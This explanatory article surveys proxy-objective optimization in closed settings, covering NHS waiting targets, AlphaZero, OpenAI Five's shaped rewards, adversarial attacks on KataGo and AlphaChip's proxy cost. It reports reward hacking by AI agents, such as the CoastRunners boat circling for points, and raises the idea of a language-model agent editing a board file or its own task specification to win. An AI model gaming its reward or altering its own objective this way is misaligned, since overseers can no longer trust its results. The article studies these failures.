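# Where optimizing a proxy objective has worked: games, chip layout, cooling control and other closed settings

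## Proxy objectives, closed worlds and what counts as success

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems work by optimization, which means they compare large numbers of possible actions, designs or programs and keep whichever scores best on a numerical measure. The measure is usually a proxy, something a computer can calculate that is close to what the designers care about. A system that searches hard enough may raise its score without doing the job. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of this when they published *Specification gaming* (2020).

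In some settings, optimizing a proxy hard has given useful results without serious harm. Programs have beaten the best human Go players, laid out parts of computer chips, run the cooling of data centers and held plasma in shape inside a fusion device. What did those settings have in common, and how much of it is missing when an AI agent browses the web or runs commands on a computer? The answers depend on how we define a few terms that people often use loosely.

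### One waiting-time target

In the early 2000s the British government wanted patients in English hospitals to get better emergency care. This was its true goal, which is what the designers of a system want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Nobody can measure "better care" directly, so the government set a target for the share of patients who spent no more than four hours in the emergency department, which staff could measure. That share was a proxy objective, the measurable quantity that a system maximizes or minimizes in place of the true goal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, report that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004.

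A hospital can score well on a target while giving poor care. Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new patients' waiting times by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood cite an estimate that at least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. The proxy gap is the difference between how a result scores on the proxy and how well it serves the true goal, and in Bristol it was wide. When both are numbers on the same scale, the gap can be found by subtraction. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a "reward gap" as the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given situation and action. Hospitals and most builders of AI systems have no number for the true goal, so they have to estimate the gap from other evidence.

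Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches for high proxy scores, for example how many candidates it compares. Ambulance services in England and Wales offer a rough comparison, because both countries set the same target but England put more pressure on services to meet it. The target was to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. From the end of 2002, an English service that failed its key targets risked a public rating of zero stars, and its chief executive risked dismissal. Wales had no such ratings. Of the 17 English services for which Bevan and Hood had comparable figures, one beat the target in the year to March 2000 and 14 did in the year to March 2005. In Wales, the share of these calls reached within eight minutes stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004. Some of the English gain may exist only in the records, since Bevan and Hood also found evidence of gaming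 around this target.

AI researchers call what the Bristol clinics did reward hacking, which means scoring high on the proxy in a way that defeats the true goal. They also call it specification gaming, but they use the terms inconsistently. For example, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives the two names as synonyms and then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking.

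The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The popular wording comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong as a universal statement, and the four-hour target, which managers had strong reasons to chase, is a counterexample of sorts. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the policy cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes, led doctors to treat more intensively and admit more people, and reduced mortality by 14%. How hard a particular proxy can be optimized before it diverges from the real goal is a separate question, with its own mathematical theory.

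### Reinforcement learning and search

Several of the best-known systems used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent is in some state (the position on a board, the temperatures in a building), takes an action, and then receives a number called a reward. Its policy is the rule that links each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. Training consists of running a policy, adding up the rewards, adjusting the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and repeating this, sometimes many millions of times. Because early policies are bad, engineers usually run this loop in a simulator, a program that computes what would happen next, before using real equipment.

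*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example of how optimizing a proxy reward can lead to a worse result. A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 2. Training on this reward pushes the robot toward the plan the owner values less. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, it still omits the kitchen, but no plan with a higher score is worth less to the owner.

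Reinforcement learning is one kind of search. Other systems search over moves in a game, positions for components on a chip, or lines of code, but they all produce candidates, score them, keep the better ones, and produce variations. Skalse and colleagues stress that "optimizing" here means running a process that tends to move toward higher scores, not necessarily finding the best possible answer. A stronger process can therefore behave quite differently from a weaker one on the same objective. Krakovna and colleagues note that when the objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate and unwanted solution that a poorer one would have missed.

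### What makes a world closed

A closed world is a setting in which the designers can list in advance the relevant states, available actions and effects. In an open world, the system can meet situations, take actions or cause effects that nobody listed. The rules of chess count as a list of its positions because they generate every one, even though there are too many to write out. "Relevant" means relevant to the true goal or to possible harm, so the same program can be in a closed world for one purpose and an open world for another.

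The effects are usually the hardest to list. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume a system cannot alter the specification of its own task. This assumption holds for an agent in a sandboxed simulator but fails in the real world, where the objective is a file on some computer or a preference in somebody's head, and an agent may be able to change either. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a designer can usually patch an objective against any single failure once it has been identified, but that a complex environment has too many possible failures to list and exclude beforehand. Such an environment is open in the sense defined here.

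The term "closed world" is easy to confuse with the closed-world assumption in logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalized in 1978. Under that assumption, whatever is not known to be true is treated as false. If an airline's timetable shows no flight from Oslo to Lima, a travel agent concludes that the airline has none. People can apply this rule to any set of statements, rightly or wrongly, but whether a world is closed depends on the setting itself. A designer who treats a list of foreseen effects as complete is using Reiter's rule to conclude that there are no others, which is safe only if the world is closed.

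The term "small world" in decision theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A small world is a person's simplified model of a choice, with few enough possibilities to think through. Someone choosing between two jobs might consider three states of the economy and ignore the rest. This makes the decision manageable, but the labor market remains just as unpredictable, and the model may be a poor one.

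"Narrow AI" describes a system's range of competence. Its opposite is a general-purpose agent, which is usually built on a language model and carries out varied tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Narrow systems often work in open worlds, and a general language model can work in a closed one if all it can do there is propose candidates to an exact checker.

A chess program easily meets the definition of a closed world if the true goal is to win under the rules, because the rules fix the positions, the legal moves and what each move does. If the goal is instead to teach a child to enjoy chess, the child's patience becomes a relevant state, and the rules don't cover it.

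A thermostat has one input, the temperature reading, and two actions, turning the heat on and off. Its designers can list most of what matters, but not everything. For example, a lamp beside the sensor will keep the reading high while the room goes cold. The thermostat's world is therefore slightly open, but this hardly matters because the thermostat applies almost no optimization pressure. It follows a fixed rule without comparing alternatives, so it will never find a way to warm only the sensor.

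A spam filter also has just two actions, deliver or divert, but its world is open. Anyone can write any message, and senders reword theirs once a filter begins to catch them. The effects of the two actions are too varied to list briefly, since a diverted message may be an advertisement or a job offer with a deadline.

### Grades of success

Reports that an optimizer "worked" often combine three claims: that the proxy improved, that the true goal improved, and that no serious harm followed. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one of them can be true without the others.

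Improvement in the proxy is the easiest result to establish, because the system's own records contain the score, but it proves the least. Bevan and Hood argue that when a hospital's figures meet a target, neither government nor the public can tell from those figures which of four things has happened. All may be well, care may have become unacceptably poor where nobody measured it, staff may have met the target by acting against its purpose, or the figures may be ambiguous or invented. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from the Independent Social Research Foundation, describes hospitals that held patients in ambulance queues until managers were sure of seeing them in time, and that put trolleys in hallways and redesignated them as beds. The fall in mortality occurred under the same policy, and the headline percentage shows neither that fall nor these tricks.

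Showing that the true goal improved requires a baseline and a measurement that was not being optimized, such as deaths in the case of the four-hour target. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the behavior in place before optimization, called the base policy, as its baseline. It uses the term reward hacking for cases where optimizing a reasonable proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. One of its examples is a traffic simulator in which average speed is the proxy for short commutes. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Once a learning system optimizes speed, that correlation breaks down and commutes become longer than they were at the start, even though the speeds alone would suggest success.

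Avoiding serious harm is also separate from achieving the true goal. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent was supposed to stack a red toy block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside. It flipped the red block over instead, which failed the true goal completely but harmed nobody. According to Marklund and colleagues, most reward hacking in the earlier literature is benign in this way. Harm can also occur when the stated goal is met. In Bristol, new eye patients got their appointments on time while some follow-up patients lost their sight. In principle, a properly stated goal would have included the follow-up patients, making the harm another failure of the true goal. But in practice designers state their goals narrowly, and the damage may fall on people whom no one in the project is watching, so it is worth asking about harm separately.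 A lack of reported harm is also weak evidence if nobody looked for it. Bevan and Hood wanted an independent body to investigate whether reported gains were genuine and whether they came at the expense of things that are hard to measure.

### Features credited with safety

Explanations of why optimization went well in closed settings usually credit four features:

- A stationary environment, whose rules and statistics do not change over time or in response to the system.
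- A complete simulator, a program that reproduces everything about the environment that matters to the task.
- Hard constraints, limits that hold whatever the objective says, unlike a penalty that the system can trade against reward.
- Human override, the standing ability of a person to stop the system or replace its decisions, often with a fallback controller (a simpler, trusted system) ready to take over.

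Two more deserve a place beside them:

- A limited action space, meaning that the set of all actions the system is able to take is small or tightly bounded.
- A downstream check, an independent test of a result after optimization and before anyone uses it.

A setting can have some of these features and lack the rest. The spam filter has a limited action space and a modest form of override, since a reader can retrieve a message from the junk folder. But its environment keeps changing, and no simulator reproduces what senders will write next month. A feature can also be present but ineffective, as when a constraint limits the wrong quantity. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that constraints only shift the designer's difficulty from writing the right reward to writing the right constraints.

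## Board games and video games: when the score is the goal

Chess and Go are about as closed as settings can be. Designers also don't need a proxy for the goal, as they do with hospital targets and traffic speeds, because the rules define winning and a program can check for it exactly.

### How AlphaZero learns to win

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The researchers gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) but no examples of human play, and trained a separate copy for each game.

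AlphaZero is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs, neither of which is useful before training. The first, written **p**, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, is a single number that estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

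Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. Each pass follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The search favors moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that led to good positions on earlier passes, and moves that it has seldom tried. The network then estimates the value of the new position, and the search adds this estimate to the averages for the moves that led there. After many passes, the search has usually visited the best moves most often. AlphaZero chooses its move from a second set of probabilities, **π**, based on these visit counts. **π** is generally better than **p** because it reflects what the search found further ahead.

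In training, AlphaZero plays both sides of each game this way. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to get the outcome z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. If the network gave a position a value of 0.6 and the player then lost, the error is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. A forecast of −0.6 would have given an error of only 0.16. The second term gets smaller as **p** approaches **π**, so the network learns to suggest, without searching, the moves that a search would find. The third term discourages large parameter values. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn gives the network better targets.

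Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, using 5,000 specialized chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero applies most of its optimization pressure during training, so counting the candidates it compares at each move would badly understate that pressure.

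### MuZero learns its own model

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out which position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which learns to make these predictions. One learned function turns the board or the game screen into an internal state. A second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. A third produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The functions are trained only to predict the real rewards, the search results and the later outcomes, up to five steps ahead, so the internal state does not have to resemble the board.

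MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also beat the previous best method in 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, searches of up to ten seconds worked as well with its learned model as with the true rules, even though training had used searches of about a tenth of a second. In the Atari games, extra search stopped helping far sooner. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the model was less accurate there.

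MuZero used a learned model in place of the game's rules only when searching for a move. The real game still supplied each new position and the final result. A wrong prediction could therefore make MuZero play a bad move, but the wins and losses in its training data were still correct, so the objective remained exact.

### Why a win leaves almost no proxy gap

If the true goal is to win at chess under the rules, the outcome z directly records whether this happened, and no strategy can score +1 while losing. Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot could raise its reward by choosing a plan that its owner valued less, but AlphaZero can't raise its average score without getting better results against the opponents it faces, however hard it searches.

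A chess program also plays the same game in a tournament as in training, because the same rules define both. A robot trained in simulation, by contrast, may encounter friction and motors that behave differently in the real world. The rules of chess also limit what the program can do. AlphaZero can only choose a legal move, whereas a language-model agent told to win at chess may also be able to edit the file that stores the board.

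A small gap can remain between the score and the player's goal. AlphaZero scores a draw halfway between a loss and a win, which matches the usual tournament scoring of 0, ½ and 1. But for a player who must win the last round to take the title, a draw is no better than a loss, so AlphaZero's objective would be slightly wrong for that game.

### Paying for progress in Dota 2

Winning can be an exact objective and still be hard to learn from. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI built a system, OpenAI Five, that makes roughly 20,000 decisions per hero in a game lasting about 45 minutes. A win or loss at the end gives very little information about which of those decisions helped.

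Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used a shaped reward, which adds payments along the way for events that usually help a team win. Their goal was to maximize the chance of beating professional players, but the quantity that training maximized was this larger sum. Some of the weights were:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---:|
| Winning the game | 5 |
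| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Losing one's own hero | −1 |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty because a kill also brings gold and experience, which already add to the reward, and the total would otherwise get too large. The team chose most of the weights at the start, using their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later.

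On these weights alone, destroying a barracks is worth more than winning. Two adjustments reduce the problem. First, every reward except the one for winning or losing shrinks to 0.6 of its value with each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, a barracks is worth about 1.3 points, while a win is still worth 5. Second, the training subtracts the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. If both teams gather gold at the same rate and nobody attacks, neither team gains any reward.

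The designers also had to decide how much each hero's reward should depend on its teammates' rewards. They used a parameter τ, called team spirit, and gave each hero the reward (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄, where ρ is what the hero earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. At τ = 0 each hero receives only what it earned, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average. Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, but found that a lower value early in training made it easier for heroes to learn basic skills.

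Shaped rewards can go wrong by encouraging an agent to repeat an intermediate step forever. One way to prevent this is potential-based shaping, which assigns a number to every state and rewards the agent by the change in that number at each step. Ignoring any discount on later rewards, an agent that returns to its starting state receives a total of zero from shaping, so it gains nothing by going in circles. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind warn that shaping without this property can change which policy is best. OpenAI Five's rewards did not fully have this property. For example, a hero that lost gold kept the reward it had received for gaining it.

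OpenAI Five still learned to win, probably in large part because it faced an opponent. A team that only collects gold while the other side attacks will soon lose its towers and then the game. Because winning was measurable, Berner and colleagues could also check directly for a gap between the proxy and the true goal. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of its 117 heroes. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, though this figure is somewhat inflated because it counts as wins 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once.

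In a smaller experiment, the team removed the shaping and rewarded only wins and losses. The system still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but it needed much more training data. The shaped reward therefore mainly sped up learning, although Berner and colleagues think it probably influenced the system's style of play.

### The boat that never finished the race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent to maximize the score, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on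 average 20% more than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, but according to OpenAI they were the game's own score, so no one at the company had designed them as a guide to racing. The game's makers presumably expected people to race anyway. OpenAI suggests that human demonstrations, or a little human feedback on the agent's behavior, might have prevented the circling.

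CoastRunners had nearly everything that made chess a favorable setting. The agent trained in the same game it would later play, and it could act only through the boat's controls. But the score was a proxy for finishing the race, and a closed setting doesn't correct a badly chosen objective. If the researchers had wanted only a high score, the same behavior would have been a success. OpenAI Five also trained on a proxy, but its reward included winning, and detours gave its opponents an advantage, while the CoastRunners agent faced no penalty for staying in the lagoon.

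The boat did no harm because its crashes happened inside a game. The agent's actions could affect only the game, so they would have been harmless whether its objective was right or wrong. The same would be true if the agent had exploited a bug in the game's program, which is a common way for learning systems to surprise their designers.

### Attacking KataGo

Go is a good test of whether a wrong objective is the only danger, because a Go program can have an exact objective and a complete simulator. If it is the only danger, such a program should be very hard to beat. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, trains by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo.

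Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The researchers trained it from random play against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own side of each game. When its tree search reached one of KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the attacker would.

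The first attack that Wang and colleagues found relied on how Go is scored. The game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo had trained on, a player can lose territory if the opponent's stones are left inside it. The attacker left weak stones in KataGo's area, KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed and won. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a hard constraint that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

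They repeated the training against this protected version and found a different attack, which also worked against the unprotected version. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project site, describes how the attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't respond to the danger. According to Wang and colleagues, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often changes that estimate only one move before the capture.

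The attack worked even when KataGo searched deeply. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions explored before each move. The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

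The attacker plays Go so poorly that even human amateurs beat it. It wins by exploiting one weakness in KataGo, which people can learn to exploit too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

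Strong players have no such advantage when they play normally. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took a two-stone head start in a match against KataGo. Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin lost the first game but won the next two, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes his play in the last game as calm and focused on territory. The two results involve different versions of KataGo, so the difference in stones is only a rough measure of how much the trick helps.

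### Defenses that held only against known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This soon stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a later version using just 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits.

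Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, and some people suspected that this made it bad at judging large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. New attackers beat all three:

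| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same program | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defense | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
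| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves, so the mistake did not come from anything missing in the simulator.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% when its opponent used 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that more search also weakened the ring attack on the December 2023 version, whose win rate fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. But training the new attackers often took only a small fraction of the computing power that went into the programs they beat, and a human expert could copy several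 of the attacks. In the nine-round defense, finding attacks used 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Defending against a known attack therefore takes fairly little computing power, and the harder part is finding all the other attacks.

### Why this is a failure of coverage

The CoastRunners boat raised its score by circling the lagoon, while the true goal suffered. KataGo has no such proxy gap, because when it loses its ring of stones, the game records a loss, which is exactly what the designers wanted it to avoid. It loses because its training did not give it enough useful experience of the positions in which the attack works.

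No training run could visit every position. *Learning to Play* (2026) estimates that chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions and shogi 10⁷¹, and Wang and colleagues give roughly 10¹⁷² for Go. AlphaZero's 700,000 training batches contained fewer than three billion positions, counting repeats. Although the rules can generate any position, the network has to generalize to nearly all of them from the few it was trained on.

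*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) notes that standard AlphaZero training begins every self-play game from the starting position. Both sides then play with the same habits, so positions that neither would steer toward rarely come up. Idealized forms of self-play would eventually reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops far short of that. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites a distinction by Zhou and Riis between champions, which beat strong opponents, and experts, which play perfectly; by that distinction, KataGo is a champion.

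Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, since changing the network's design did not remove it. But positions missing from self-play cannot be the whole explanation, because KataGo still misjudged slightly different rings after training on many of them. The network also generalizes poorly from examples, while a beginner can learn the defense from a short explanation. Neither problem involves the objective, so a more precise definition of winning would not have helped with either.

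People had used KataGo since 2019, including professionals who studied with it, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. That is reassuring about ordinary use, where opponents are not searching for such positions, but it also means that years of good results failed to reveal a serious flaw. When researchers found it, the harm was limited to a lost game, because KataGo's moves affect only the board and the next game starts from an empty one. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences. Having an exact objective would not make those consequences less severe.

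## Chip floorplanning: when the score stands in for the goal

A program can score a finished chess game exactly and instantly, but judging a chip layout takes hours of computing. Engineers who want a program to learn from many thousands of layouts therefore have to score them with a quick estimate. The estimate used by the best-known such program, Google's AlphaChip, is a rather poor guide to the quality of the finished design, yet Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own chips.

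The two main kinds of component on a chip are macros, which are large blocks such as memories, and standard cells, which are small ones such as logic gates. A modern chip can contain thousands of macros and millions of standard cells. Macro placement, the part of floorplanning that involves deciding where the macros go, happens early. A bad placement can crowd and lengthen the wiring and slow the chip down.

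In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their floorplanning method took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts in power, performance and area. Other researchers have disputed this claim ever since.

### One block at a time

*BBOPlace-Bench* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaChip works. The program divides the chip's area into a grid and orders the macros, usually from largest to smallest. At each step the agent chooses a grid cell for the next macro. Its reward is zero until it has placed the last macro. Another program then places the standard cells, and the agent receives the negative of the layout's cost as its reward.

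The cost is a weighted sum of three estimates. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a study that they heavily revised in 2025, used these weights on the advice of Google engineers:

cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density reflects how tightly the components are packed, and congestion reflects how many wires need the same space. Engineers usually estimate wirelength by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of points that a wire must connect, then adding the rectangle's width and height. AlphaChip saves more time by grouping the standard cells into clusters, which leaves hundreds of objects to place instead of many thousands.

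This score is the proxy objective. The true goal is a chip that runs at the intended speed, uses little power, fits in the available area and can go into production. Engineers use place-and-route software to check a layout against this goal. The software adds the power supply network, places every standard cell, builds the clock distribution network, routes every wire and then repairs the problems it can. It can calculate power and timing with reasonable accuracy only after these steps.

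An exact evaluation takes several hours, according to Xue and colleagues. Google's public code, in the version that Cheng and colleagues tested, generates 256 layouts in each round of training, or 51,200 over the 200 rounds suggested in its instructions. At three hours each, evaluating them all exactly would occupy one machine for more than 17 years. Area is less of a problem because Google treats it as a hard constraint and does not optimize it, as Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) explain in *That Chip Has Sailed*.

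### How well the proxy tracks the finished design

Cheng and colleagues tested the proxy by running sets of AlphaChip layouts through the full design process and comparing their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking by each final measure. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. They ran two tests, both on a processor called Ariane. The first, from a 2023 conference paper, assumed an old 45-nanometer manufacturing process, and Goldie and colleagues reprint its results. The second used a 7-nanometer process and 30 layouts.

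| Final measure | Correlation with proxy cost, 45 nm | Correlation with proxy cost, 7 nm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of the routed wires | 0.257 | 0.402 |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| Worst timing violation | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| Total timing violation | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| Area of the standard cells | −0.010 | 0.058 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.257 means the proxy puts two randomly chosen layouts in the right order about 63% of the time. For power in the first test, the figure is 52%, barely better than chance. In the newer test, it is about 70% for wirelength and 66% for power, but only 53% to 55% for the two timing measures.

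Goldie and colleagues object that the first test left out every layout with a proxy cost above 0.9, which excluded most of the results in the critics' own main table. The second test had a similar cutoff, at 1.0. The objection is fair, because a correlation usually weakens when the sample covers a narrow range, and the proxy may well be better at telling terrible layouts from decent ones. But a program that optimizes the proxy ends up choosing among low-cost layouts, so the proxy's accuracy in that range matters most.

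Goldie and colleagues also argue that weak correlations are normal in machine learning. They say the developers of AutoDMP, another placement program, found that similar cost measures correlated with final results.

*Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) evaluated six placement programs, not including AlphaChip, on 20 circuits using the open-source design software OpenROAD. Many such programs minimize an estimate of wirelength that covers only the connections between macros, because it can be calculated as soon as the macros are in place. This estimate was only weakly correlated with the length of the finished wiring. One program, WireMask-EA, reduced the estimate by 35% compared with OpenROAD's own placer, but the finished wiring was on average 10% longer. An estimate that included the standard cells predicted the finished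 length much better.

Even the true wirelength was a poor guide to timing. On a version of Ariane, AutoDMP produced the shortest wiring of the seven methods tested and the worst timing, while MaskPlace produced the longest wiring and the best timing. A chip's speed depends on its slowest paths, but total wirelength counts wire on those paths the same as wire anywhere else. The design software had also inserted fewer buffers, the small amplifiers that speed up signals on long wires, in AutoDMP's layout. This saved area and power but made signals late.

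The quality of a proxy can also depend on which software computes it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EGGPlacer*, applied four versions of their placement program to 20 circuits. They then used two different programs to place the standard cells, and estimated the wirelength each time. The two programs use closely related methods, but estimates from one put pairs of layouts in the same order as the final wirelength 72.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the other. The rank correlations were 0.660 and 0.918, where 1 is perfect agreement. The better estimates came from the same software suite that later routed the wires. A proxy for wirelength can therefore be quite good if it matches the rest of the design process. Zhou and colleagues leave a comparable proxy for timing to future work.

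### Six layouts of one processor

Correlations can hide how badly a proxy misleads in a single case. Cheng and colleagues compared six 45-nanometer layouts of one of their test designs, BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros.

One layout came from simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, which minimized the same proxy cost as AlphaChip. The method makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps those that lower the proxy cost. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a change for the worse, but less often as the search goes on. Cheng and colleagues ran 80 searches in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced all of them with copies of the best eight.

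| Layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Power (mW) | Total timing violation (ns) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −3,012.8 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −1,486.5 |
| Commercial program from Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −356.2 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −1,203.4 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −868.0 |
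| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −321.9 |

The last column shows the total timing violation. This design's target clock ticked every 1.3 nanoseconds, and signals have to arrive before the next tick. The total adds up how late all the late signals are, so it can be far longer than a single tick. A value closer to zero is better.

Of the six layouts, the one produced by simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost and the worst timing, while the human layout had the highest proxy cost and the best timing. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs, the layout with the lower proxy cost had worse timing. The slowest signal was 0.230 nanoseconds late in the annealed layout and 0.097 in the human one, so the annealed chip would have to run at a noticeably slower clock speed.

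The components of the cost help explain this. The two layouts had the same wirelength estimate, 0.054, although the annealed one ended up with about 12% more wire. The entire difference in cost came from density, 0.711 against 1.158, and congestion, 0.936 against 1.260. But the place-and-route software wired both layouts without breaking any manufacturing rules. The search had therefore reduced crowding that was not causing a problem, and the cost did not measure the delays.

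BlackParrot at 45 nanometers is an extreme example. Cheng and colleagues tested three designs in three manufacturing processes, and only in this combination did the layout with the best proxy cost have the worst timing and the layout with the worst proxy cost have the best timing. Still, in five of the nine combinations, the human layout had the worst proxy cost and the best total timing, or tied for the best. The human experts were not trying to minimize proxy cost, and anyone who used it to compare their layouts with a machine's would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

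### The dispute over AlphaChip

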